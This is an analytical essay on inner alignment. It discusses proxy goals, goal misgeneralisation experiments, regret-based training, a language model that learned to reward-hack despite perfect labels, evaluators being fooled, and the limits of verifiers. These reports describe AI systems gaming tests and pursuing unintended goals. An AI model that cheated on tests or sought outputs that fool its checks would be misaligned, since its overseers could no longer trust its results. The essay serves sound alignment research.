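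Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think that an expensive objective would make inner alignment harder. Their argument, about trained systems that search for the option that best serves an internal goal, has four steps:

1. Training scores what a system does and never inspects its goal, so any goal that produces the same outputs earns the same score.
2. A system has limited computation for each decision. If it pursues the exact objective, it has to work out how each option affects that objective. If it pursues a simpler quantity that usually rises and falls with the objective, it can skip most of this work.
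3. It can use the computation it saves to find better options.
4. Those options score higher on the exact objective, so the learning algorithm strengthens the simpler goal.

For example, suppose a system can use 1,000 units of computation on a decision, and its options have true values spread evenly from 0 to 100. Computing an option's true value takes 100 units, so a system that pursues the exact objective can examine ten options, and the best of them is worth about 91 on average. A system with a proxy goal needs only one unit per option, so it can examine 1,000. If the proxy is always within 1 of the true value, the option this system picks is worth at least 97.9 on average. The system with the wrong goal therefore scores higher on the exact objective.

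The more computation the objective takes, the stronger this pressure becomes. If computing one option's true value took all 1,000 units, the system pursuing the exact objective could examine only one option, which would be worth 50 on average.

Human evolution shows the same effect. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people came to care about food, company and avoiding pain. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who wants to avoid pain doesn't need to work this out.

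They also expect proxy goals to appear earlier in training. A system that pursues the proxies only needs to model how its acts affect them, while one that pursues the objective itself may also need to model how the proxies affect the objective. Training improves a network in small steps, so the simpler system will probably develop first.

Christiano finds the comparison with evolution less worrying. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thinks people could breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans but also friendly and docile. He is also optimistic about checking systems by studying their internal workings and searching for inputs that make them misbehave. An exact objective would help with that search wherever designers could compute it, because they would know which behaviour counted as a mistake.

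A system could also keep the exact objective as its final goal and use easily computed rules for ordinary decisions, as an indirect utilitarian does. This takes hardly more computation than pursuing the proxy. But training rewards the ability to notice and replace a bad rule only if the rules sometimes fail during training, so whether it produces such a system may depend on how often they do.

Designers could build the search into the system and train a separate component to predict the objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that training would then reward accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would lead to equally good behaviour. To train this component, designers need the objective's true value for at least some outcomes, and its predictions may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

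### Correct rewards and wrong goals

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it in several video games with correct rewards. In CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is its only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

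An agent was trained in a maze where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward function was correct, but nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered.

The CoinRun agent also has a *critic*, which learns to predict future reward and guides the agent's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, although the critic rated the positions just before the wall more highly. The same exact reward had therefore produced one mistake in the critic and a different one in the agent's behavior.

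In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while a partner demonstrated that order. They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and lost more reward than an agent moving at random would have, even though it could observe its negative rewards.

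An agent's own success can also create the new situation. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more trees remained. At first the agent was so unskilled that chopping faster always earned more. It learned to chop too fast, and once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree before learning to slow down. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them to extinction. A correct reward can eventually penalise such a mistake, but the damage may be permanent by then.

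More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct the goal after training instead. Their standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, hardly better than the 55.50 per cent for a simple program that kept moving right. Their method then used new levels without rewards to produce two guesses about the true reward. A person compared an image for each guess and chose the right one, and after further training the agent reached the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Outsiders cannot easily check this result, because the method is proprietary, and some of the researchers work for the company behind it. The person's choice was also easy, whereas two guesses about a moral objective might differ only in cases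 that nobody can evaluate.

### Searching for the situations that matter

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why an agent may still learn to follow a proxy when training rarely corrects it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the true goal and a proxy call for different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent, even though it would fail badly in a world where the two goals usually differ.

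Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, its regret is high whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so training concentrates on those levels until the mouse goes to the cheese. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible, however the mix of levels changes.

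In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of three games until about 10 per cent of levels separated the true goal from the proxy. In the third game, 1 per cent was enough. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels separated the two.

These methods depend on how much reward an agent could have earned. One version estimated this from the highest reward the agent had achieved on each level, and it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and treasure chests. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best possible reward exactly, their most flexible method succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

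This is good evidence that an exact objective can help with inner alignment if designers can compute it. But calculating regret requires the values of both the agent's choice and the best alternative, and both may be intractable for a rich moral objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels. If designers used an approximate moral score, the search for high regret might concentrate training on situations where the score is wrong.

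Even a reliable reward may not control how a system reaches its answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout prompted a language model to cheat on programming tasks, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the rest without the prompt. The model became more likely to cheat, even on tasks drawn from the same distribution. The training set had only 146 examples, but they included the model's reasoning. In an analysis added to the paper, 50 per cent of the reasoning mentioned a test case and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on honest answers had apparently strengthened the habit of thinking about the tests. A moral objective that scores only outcomes could likewise fail to control the reasoning behind them.

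None of these experiments directly confirms that training favours goals because they take less computation. The CoinRun agents may have picked up "move right" simply because it was easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't show that the agents run an internal search. But the rewards in the games were exact and easy to compute, so an exact objective was not enough to make the agents pursue the intended goal.

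### Whether the objective has to become the goal

Christiano mostly uses the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for a two-step plan, because he thinks people usually can't divide a system's problems that way. In the plan he described on the podcast AXRP (2021), designers develop an objective that captures what people want, ideally exactly, and then build a system that adopts it and optimises for nothing else. He noted an ambiguity in this plan, since the objective used in training ranks systems or their behaviour, whereas the system is supposed to adopt a goal about the world. Plans to train on a formal objective need some way to get from one to the other.

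In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, rejects both steps. He compares a loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, to a sculptor's chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Each score changes the network a little, and the habits these changes leave behind are what matter. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by rewarding it for lifting its front paws. That reward misstates what the trainer wants, but it helps the dog learn to stand.

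If Turner is right, an exact score is unnecessary for producing good goals. It isn't sufficient either, because a system can learn habits that earn high scores in training without adopting what the score measures as its goal. This challenges the step to line 3 of the original argument, where designers who cannot compute the objective train on an approximation. They still need a score they can compute, but they could choose it for its effects on the system, even if it approximates the objective badly.

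Turner supports this view with human psychology. The brain's reward system shapes what people care about, but people don't simply pursue its rewards. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, though he will never be rewarded for it. Turner concludes that the only values we know to be compatible with human life arose from what researchers would call failures of inner alignment. He also thinks an AI could care about many things, as people do, and still be safe if it cared strongly enough about people.

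Turner also objects to systems that do adopt their evaluations as a goal. A system whose goal is to find plans rated highly for producing diamonds doesn't have the goal of producing diamonds, and it will look for plans that fool the evaluator. He is 95 per cent confident that any such evaluator can be fooled. This objection is strong against pursuing an approximate score but weaker against pursuing the formal objective itself, because an exact function of real outcomes doesn't overrate any plan.

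The comparison with people is less reassuring than Turner suggests. Similar reward systems have produced both generous and cruel people, and Turner says he has not yet worked out which motivations in an AI would lead to good outcomes. Human-like values might also disappoint those who want a formal objective. A utilitarian who thinks most people care far too little about strangers and animals would not be satisfied with an AI that cared about them as little as most people do.

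### Defining inner alignment by performance

Designers could define inner alignment by a system's results, which avoids the question of what the system wants. Let f be a function, defined by a mathematical formula, that gives every string of text a value between 0 and 1. There may be no program that can compute f. The task is to find an efficient algorithm that reads the formula and writes a string whose expected value, judged by people's own probabilities, is at least as high as that of any string a person or organisation could have produced while trying to maximise f. Since a person could have written "do nothing", the algorithm's output should be at least as good in expectation as doing nothing.

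This definition makes sense even when f is uncomputable, and it separates the technical problem from the choice of moral objective. It doesn't specify how to train the algorithm. Designers could give it many functions that they can compute, score its answers, and hope that it does equally well on functions that they can't. But on every function used in training, the goals "write a string with a high value of f" and "write a string that the scoring program rates highly" would lead to the same answers. When nobody can compute f, there may be a scoring program that only approximates it, and the two goals can then lead to different answers. The final task would be a new situation of the kind that causes goal misgeneralisation.

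### What a verifier cannot decide

Melo and colleagues proved that no program can check every possible AI model for the right goal, so designers can't always rely on inspecting the finished system if training can't guarantee that goal. In their proof, a computable *judge* takes an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". A *verifier* would take a model's code and determine whether the judge would accept all of the model's outputs.

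No verifier can always be right about whether a model is acceptable. Suppose a model contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier accepts the model, the model produces an unacceptable output, and if the verifier rejects it, the model produces only acceptable ones, so the verifier is wrong either way. This result follows from Rice's theorem and holds however simple the judge of outputs is.

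A verifier can avoid the contradiction if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Designers can also restrict themselves to systems they know how to check. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with components that designers have proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that keep the result acceptable. This yields an unlimited number of proven systems, though most possible systems remain unproven.

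Stopping is their example of a property that survives combination. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always produces an answer. Designers may lose this guarantee if they put the network inside a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting, but they can restore it with a counter that forces the system to stop. If a system always stops, designers can in principle test it on every input. Complete testing is still hopeless, because even a network that reads 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has a 302-digit number of possible inputs.

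Moral acceptability is less likely to be preserved when acts are combined, because acts that are harmless separately can do harm together. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a system will stop makes it possible to check whether the system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

They also describe a much less demanding safeguard. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one it accepts. This works whatever goal the network has learned. But designers who could compute a moral objective quickly enough to use it as a judge could probably also train on it. If the judge is an approximation, the proof guarantees only that the approximation accepts every output, and a network with the wrong goal could search for harmful outputs that pass.

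### Values in words

An exact formula may be a poor way to describe values to a language model. A formula that identifies even one particular person is extremely hard to write, and QACI needs elaborate machinery to locate a single computer file. But a model that has learned English can understand the short instruction "do what this user would want". *Constitutional AI*, a training method developed by Anthropic, has a model use this ability to judge responses against written principles.

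Hubinger and colleagues' argument gives another reason to state the objective in words. If training favours goals that take little computation, a network may adopt a concept it already has, such as kindness, more readily than a sum of welfare over centuries. But designers then lose the clear standard that an exact function provides, because two people can read the same principle and disagree about whether a response violates it.

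Training may also change the model's concepts. If "harmless" responses earn reward, its concept of harmlessness may drift towards whatever the reward favours, and a model that grades itself will then apply the altered concept. Even without this pressure, ordinary concepts can fail in new situations. A program that recognises cats in indoor photographs may miss them in drone photographs, and what a person wants is much harder to recognise.

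A written principle could tell an AI to obey its owner, which would avoid the need for a moral theory. Critics worry that a perfectly obedient AI would remove a limit on power, because dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. They would rather give an AI its own conception of the good, and some think this doesn't have to be a final theory. The AI would instead divide its confidence among many moral views, and protect people's basic welfare and the institutions that allow moral debate to continue.

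The AI would revise that confidence only as far as new arguments or experience required. Suppose it gives three moral theories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new argument justifies raising the third to 0.4. The smallest revision that does this, measured by KL divergence, keeps the ratio between the other two, which fall to 0.375 and 0.225.

This rule is exact, but people don't agree on which arguments should change the probabilities it assigns to moral theories, or by how much. If calculating what each theory recommends is intractable, calculating what the mixture recommends is generally intractable too. Whether moral debate is protected may be easier to evaluate than total future welfare, because people can observe whether courts still work and critics can publish. But designers would have to train the AI on signs like these, and it might learn to preserve the signs after the debate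 had stopped.
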